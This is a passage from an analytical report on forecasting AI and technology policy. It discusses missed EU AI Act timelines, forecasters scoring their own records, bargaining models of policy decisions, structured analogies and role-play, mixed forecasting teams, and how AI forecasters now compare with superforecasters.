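Secrecy may not fully explain forecasters' errors about China, because they also misjudged the European Union, which publishes its drafts, debates and deadlines in English. In January 2024, Boston Global Forum's *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024), a repost from *MIT Technology Review*, predicted that the EU's AI Act would "kick in fairly quickly". In the most optimistic case, bans on some uses of AI would apply by the end of the year. Companies developing the models behind systems like ChatGPT would have one year to comply after the law entered into force, and most others would have two.

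The law entered into force in August 2024. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, roughly as expected. The main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and education, were due in August 2026. When companies were asking for a pause in July 2025, a spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied that there was "no stop the clock". Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. In 2026, both the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed those dates.

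Forecasters wrongly assumed that the EU's law would apply as written and that China's plan would go ahead. In both cases, the official timetable overstated how soon the rules would arrive. The Commission's spokesman was as well placed to know as Brazil's legislative leaders had been, but predicted the outcome no better. A Brussels specialist might have noticed delays in the technical standards that companies needed for compliance. Because this information was public and in English, knowing that it mattered was more useful than being able to read it.

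### Forecasters who mark their own work

A few China specialists have scored their own predictions. In 2013, Yan Xuetong, a leading international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, published a book with 298 predictions about the world in 2023. In The East is Read's *Yan Xuetong*, a translation of his review, Yan counts 243.5 of the 296 he could check as correct, or 82.3 per cent. He gave himself half a point for predicting that China and the United States would have the most internet users, because India had overtaken the United States.

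Yan has a lifetime of first-hand knowledge of China, but he admits in a review of his own forecasts that national pride made him too optimistic about its growth. A foreigner might not have had that bias. Yan also failed to foresee that several of China's neighbours would move closer to the United States, or that China would lose its place as America's largest trading partner.

But 82.3 per cent means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Yan treats anything above 65 per cent as proof of a sound method and compares his record with weather forecasts, but he doesn't explain why 65 per cent is the right benchmark. One way to allow for difficulty is to measure how much of the possible improvement over a simple rule the forecaster achieved:

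Skill = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (1 − baseline accuracy)

| Accuracy of a simple rule on the same predictions | Yan's skill |
|---|---|
| 65 per cent | 0.49 |
| 80 per cent | 0.12 |
| 85 per cent | −0.18 |

A forecaster who assumed that existing trends would continue would have done almost as well as Yan if that assumption was right 80 per cent of the time, and better than him if it was right 85 per cent of the time. Yan says he did best at predicting the balance of power between large countries, because it changes slowly, and that predictions matching mainstream opinion contribute little even when they come true. Many of the 296 predictions must also depend on one another, since faster Chinese growth would make a whole group of them come true together.

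Another problem is that Yan's predictions lack probabilities. His Brier score would be about 0.18 if he was certain of all of them, and about 0.15 if he had given each an 82 per cent chance of being right. Neither score shows whether he knew which predictions were risky, which is what a government would most want to know.

SinoInsider, a consultancy that studies Chinese elite politics, made 32 predictions for 2025. Its *China 2025 Outlook Review* marks 27 of them "verified" and gives its accuracy as 84.4 per cent. Many of the predictions were easy, such as that rumours about Xi's health would continue, that the property market would not recover, and that the United States would keep strengthening its support for Taiwan. The marking could also have been stricter. SinoInsider verified its prediction that Hong Kong's economy would deteriorate further, while noting that Hong Kong had avoided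 a recession. It also verified a prediction that Washington would intensify technological competition, including with new restrictions. There is evidence for that, but in 2025 Washington also let Nvidia resume selling the H20 chip to China and agreed to let it sell the H200.

Fourteen of the 32 predictions contain the word "could", which makes them almost impossible to disprove. Even so, SinoInsider marked only ten of these (71 per cent) as verified, compared with 17 of the other 18 (94 per cent). Its analysts seem to have used "could" when they were less sure, and their doubt was justified. However, about two-thirds of the 18 firmer predictions were that something would continue or fail to improve, so the analysts may only have known that things usually stay the same.

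If SinoInsider had replaced "could" with 71 per cent and its firmer wording with 94 per cent, its Brier score would have been 0.119, compared with 0.132 for giving all 32 predictions 84.4 per cent. These percentages were chosen with hindsight, and the gain is small. But the gain comes from the analysts' own knowledge of which predictions were doubtful, which they could have recorded at the start of the year by writing a probability beside each one.

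## Using specialists' knowledge in models and teams

SinoInsider's analysts had some idea which of their predictions were doubtful but never expressed that doubt as probabilities. Specialists may be much better at knowing the facts than at turning them into a forecast, which is a separate task. Researchers have therefore tried leaving the forecasting to a formula, to role-players or to people with a good forecasting record. AI systems can now do it too.

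### A bargaining model

The political scientist Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, describes two versions of a model he has been developing since the 1980s. Specialists list the actors with a say in a decision and rate each one on the position it argues for, the influence it could have if everyone tried as hard as they could, and the priority it gives the issue. The specialists don't have to predict the outcome.

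The simplest way to turn these ratings into a forecast is a weighted average:

Predicted outcome = Σ(influence × concern × position) ÷ Σ(influence × concern)

Suppose three ministries disagree about how many months companies should have to comply with a new AI rule.

| Ministry | Position | Influence | Concern | Influence × concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 24 months | 50 | 80 | 4,000 |
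| Security | 6 months | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |
| Science | 12 months | 40 | 50 | 2,000 |

(24 × 4,000 + 6 × 4,000 + 12 × 2,000) ÷ 10,000 = 14.4 months

The security ministry has twice the industry ministry's influence but cares half as much, so the two have equal weight in the forecast. If the security ministry's concern doubled to 80, the forecast would fall to 12 months. If the industry ministry wanted 12 months instead of 24, the forecast would fall to 9.6 months. In this example, a mistake about what one ministry wants changes the forecast more than a mistake about how much another one cares.

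Bueno de Mesquita's original model goes further and works out who would challenge whom. The expected value to one actor of challenging another is:

s[PW + (1 − P)L] + (1 − s)W

Here s is the chance that the other side resists, which depends on how much it cares about the issue. P is the challenger's chance of winning if it does, and W and L are the values of winning and losing. Suppose W is 1, L is 0 and the science ministry is left out. The industry ministry would have a one in three chance of beating the security ministry, but the security ministry would resist only 40 per cent of the time, so a challenge is worth 0.4 × ⅓ + 0.6 = 0.73. A weak ministry may therefore have good reason to challenge a strong one that is more concerned with other issues. The full calculation also counts the support each side expects from others and compares the result with the value of doing nothing.

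The newer model adds a rating for each actor's resolve, or how firmly it will hold out for its position. Every pair of actors then bargains in repeated rounds, making offers and learning how tough the other side is, until another round would leave the average actor worse off.

### The CIA's figures

Stanley Feder evaluated the original model at the CIA, where government analysts supplied the ratings. Bueno de Mesquita reports that the model was right about 90 per cent of the time in more than 1,700 cases. Kesten Green objected in 2002 that the analysts' forecasts had also been right about 90 per cent of the time. But Feder had also counted how often each forecast was exactly right, which he called hitting the bull's-eye. The model's forecasts were exactly right about 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as the analysts', and the model was right when the two disagreed.

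The comparison is clever because both sets of forecasts drew on the same people's knowledge. If the figures are sound, the analysts knew enough to forecast much more precisely than they did.

Outsiders can't check the figures, though. Bueno de Mesquita admits that most of the published assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy, and the CIA has declassified some of the questions but not the years it asked them. The analysts' vagueness may account for part of the gap. The Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita is a senior fellow, quotes Feder as saying that the CIA's analyses, even when right, were vague compared with the model's forecasts. The model always produces a point on the scale, and analysts required to do the same might have hit the bull's-eye more often. The figures also don't show whether the bargaining calculations helped, because averaging the positions might have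 worked just as well.

### Tests on EU laws

European Union decisions allow a more open test. For *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues used experts' judgments to place each actor's position on a scale from 0 to 100 for 162 disputed issues in 66 proposed laws. They compared several models' predictions with what the EU decided. Golub (2020) reports in *Power in the European Union* that the most accurate model was the weighted average from the example above, with voting power as the measure of influence. Its predictions were typically off by 17 to 27 points, and a plain average of the positions was just as accurate. If outcomes were spread evenly along the scale, always guessing 50 would miss by an average of 25 points.

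Estimates of influence seem to be the weakest of the models' inputs. When researchers asked 18 practitioners to rate the European Parliament's power under one legislative procedure, the answers ranged from 44 to 100. For the European Commission, they ranged from 22 to 100. Golub suggests that people from different professional backgrounds had different policy areas in mind. Formal voting power is a poor substitute, since countries with more votes are no better at getting what they want. The experts probably helped most by saying what each government wanted.

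Bueno de Mesquita ran both his models on the same data and on nine extra issues for which experts had also rated resolve. The table shows the average error, in points, when every actor has equal influence.

| Issues | New model | Original model | Average weighted by concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine issues with ratings of resolve | 8.9 | 21.5 | 11.8 |
| 37 issues with no existing EU policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
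| All 162 issues | 22.8 | 30.2 | 22.5 |

The original model, which Feder evaluated, did worst in every row. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier study, quoted by the Hoover Institution, that gave the model a 97 per cent probability of being right on 21 European decisions. Bueno de Mesquita attributes the poor results to EU members dealing with one another constantly and trading favours, while the models assume harder bargaining. He picked out the 37 issues because they should have involved harder bargaining. But the original model did badly on those too, so his explanation fits only the new model's results.

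The new model's best result depends heavily on its ratings of each actor's resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor the same middling rating, the average error on the nine issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2, nearly twice the weighted average's error. Specialists who can tell a firm position from a bluff may therefore make such a model much more accurate, but the test covered only nine issues, and the model's inventor ran it.

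A ministry could start with a simple version, which is to list the actors, find out what they want and average their positions. This would have worked well for China's 2023 generative AI rules, because any average that gave some weight to the companies and scholars who wanted looser rules would have predicted a softer final text. The method is much less useful for predicting when the Chamber will vote on the Brazilian bill. It also depends on knowing the actors' positions, which a specialist may have to guess when a government is secretive.

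### Structured analogies and role-playing

Green and J. Scott Armstrong's experts had been right only 32 per cent of the time about eight disguised conflicts. In another paper from 2007, the two researchers asked experts to list similar past conflicts, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of those possible in the new conflict. An administrator then derived the forecast from these answers. This method, which Green and Armstrong call structured analogies, was right 46 per cent of the time. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60 per cent of the time.

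That last group may have been better forecasters anyway, or may have had easier conflicts to forecast, since a familiar kind of dispute brings more cases to mind. Still, the result is encouraging for regional specialists, who know many past cases. Sheehan and Webster each had a good analogy for China's AI law. Listing both analogies and rating each would have made it harder to rely on only one.

Thinking about each party's point of view helped much less than acting out the parties' roles. In 2011, Green and Armstrong reported that naval postgraduate students who considered each party's point of view in nine conflicts predicted the decisions correctly 31 per cent of the time, and undergraduates 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. When groups of students played the parties and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60 per cent of the time. Perhaps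 nobody can work out alone how several parties will react to one another's moves.

The role-players were novices, so the experiment offers no direct support for regional expertise. But somebody has to write the role descriptions, and for a dispute between Chinese ministries that person would need to know what each ministry fears and what it can block. The best experiment would compare role-plays based on a specialist's descriptions with role-plays based on a generalist's, and would use many more conflicts, since a method can score well on eight or nine by luck.

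### Specialists and proven forecasters in one team

Specialists can also write the questions and gather the evidence while people with a good forecasting record set the probabilities. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* cites a 2023 review by Atanasov and Himmelstein that supports this division of labour. The review ranked kinds of measure by how well they identify accurate forecasters. Accuracy on earlier questions came first, followed by closeness to the consensus, habits such as frequent updating, and traits such as intelligence. Measures of expertise, such as knowledge tests, came last.

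Choosing a good question is a different skill from forecasting the answer. A generalist might ask whether China will pass an AI law next year. A specialist would know to ask whether the legislature's next plan will move AI to the list of scheduled bills, because people can check the answer much sooner.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tried a version of this in 2021 on the platform that later became RAND's. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes the method. CSET interviewed 17 people from the US Defense Department, industry and academia about what a better or worse future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley would look like, and what might bring it about. From their answers, CSET chose 19 events and trends to forecast, such as China shooting at another country's vessel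 in the South China Sea within six months. Both the 17 interviewees and a crowd of 382 people on the platform made forecasts.

Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve, and seven expected it to stay the same or get worse. The two groups' forecasts differed significantly on three measures: the value of big technology companies' defence contracts, those companies' revenue, and the share of Americans with little confidence in the military. On all three, the crowd's forecasts were closer to those of the less hopeful group. With 19 comparisons and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, so the three may not all be real. But the exercise reduced a vague argument to a few specific disagreements that later events could settle.

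Page compared the forecasts without scoring them, so the trial can't show whether the crowd was right or whether the specialists' questions helped. In addition, the subject was American policy, and the people interviewed were insiders on it. The trends ran for about three years, so someone could score most of the forecasts now.

Mixed teams have to take care when they combine their forecasts. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* tested a formula on 694,442 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. It gave more weight to people who were accurate and updated often, then pushed the average, p, away from 50 per cent:

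Adjusted forecast = p^1.5 ÷ (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

This adjustment turns 70 per cent into 78, and it beat the more elaborate statistical methods in the study. But it makes sense only when people have different evidence. If everyone on a team has read the same specialist's briefing, their agreement on 70 per cent may be little more than one person's opinion repeated, and raising it to 78 per cent would make the specialist's mistakes worse.

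One precaution is to have the forecasters write down a probability before they read the specialist's briefing and another afterwards. Comparing the two would also measure what the specialist adds. If, over enough questions, the team's Brier score is 0.20 before the briefings and 0.17 after them, the specialist has improved the score by 0.03 without making any forecasts.

### AI forecasters

AI systems have roughly caught up with very good human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compares the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of the ten best AI systems in a contest on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points a question on Metaculus's scale, effectively a tie (p = 0.935), whereas they had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. In September, an AI took first place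 for the first time in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on a wide variety of events, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

The comparison with superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025), the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

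Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, so the institute must estimate how they would do on today's questions. The institute acknowledges that this estimate grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment also cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared. The Metaculus contest is the better evidence because people and AI systems competed in the same season.

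A more serious objection for a ministry is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price on some questions. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of the 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. A system could therefore do well by staying close to it. Many questions about foreign technology policy, such as whether a Brazilian committee will report a bill, attract few bettors and so would have no market price to copy.

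Ministries also ask conditional questions, such as whether China would restrict another mineral if Washington tightened its chip controls. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

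Both people and AI systems have kept underestimating AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, that year. AI did solve one, so the forecast scores 0.9025. Someone predicting AI policy needs to anticipate the AI advances that governments will react to, and even the best human and AI forecasters have not reliably predicted those advances.

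For most other questions, a ministry can now use AI to get a forecast as good as a good generalist's, cheaply and immediately. The choice between a specialist and a generalist then depends on what the specialist can add to the AI forecast.

### What machine translation replaces

Overall scores can't show how well AI systems forecast when the best evidence is in Chinese or Portuguese. A direct test would give one system the same questions with English sources only, then with machine-translated local sources added, and then with a specialist's note as well. If its Brier score went from 0.20 to 0.17 and then to 0.16, the translated sources would account for three-quarters of the improvement. The order matters because a specialist's note might help more if the system had seen only English sources.

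Reading the local language is the easiest part of regional expertise to replace. A forecaster who knew no Portuguese could have used translation software to read Hugo Motta's explanation of the delay to Brazil's AI bill on the day it appeared. Software can also go through far more newspapers than any specialist could, but it is limited to published material.

Understanding what official wording implies is harder than translating it. A good translation of China's 2023 legislative plan would keep the words "prepare to submit", but the reader still has to notice the hedge and know how often such promises come true. An AI system could find out by counting how many bills in that category in old plans reached the legislature within a year. This suggests that AI can replace some knowledge of institutions too, at least where the record is public and someone thinks to ask.

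Contacts are different because they can provide information that isn't in any text, such as what an official says over dinner. That information isn't always a better guide, as the Brazilian leaders' missed date of 27 May shows, but it can settle a question when it concerns a decision that leaders have already made. A machine can replace some of what a specialist learns from time in a country. It can count how few bills a legislature passes before an election, but it may have no record of how people in the ministries behave when a minister is about to lose a dispute.

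Easy access to translation could also make generalists overconfident. Someone who can suddenly read 500 Chinese articles about one rule might grow more confident without becoming more accurate, as Slovic's handicappers did. A specialist might now be most useful for picking out the few articles that matter and pointing out when several articles rely on the same official's remark.
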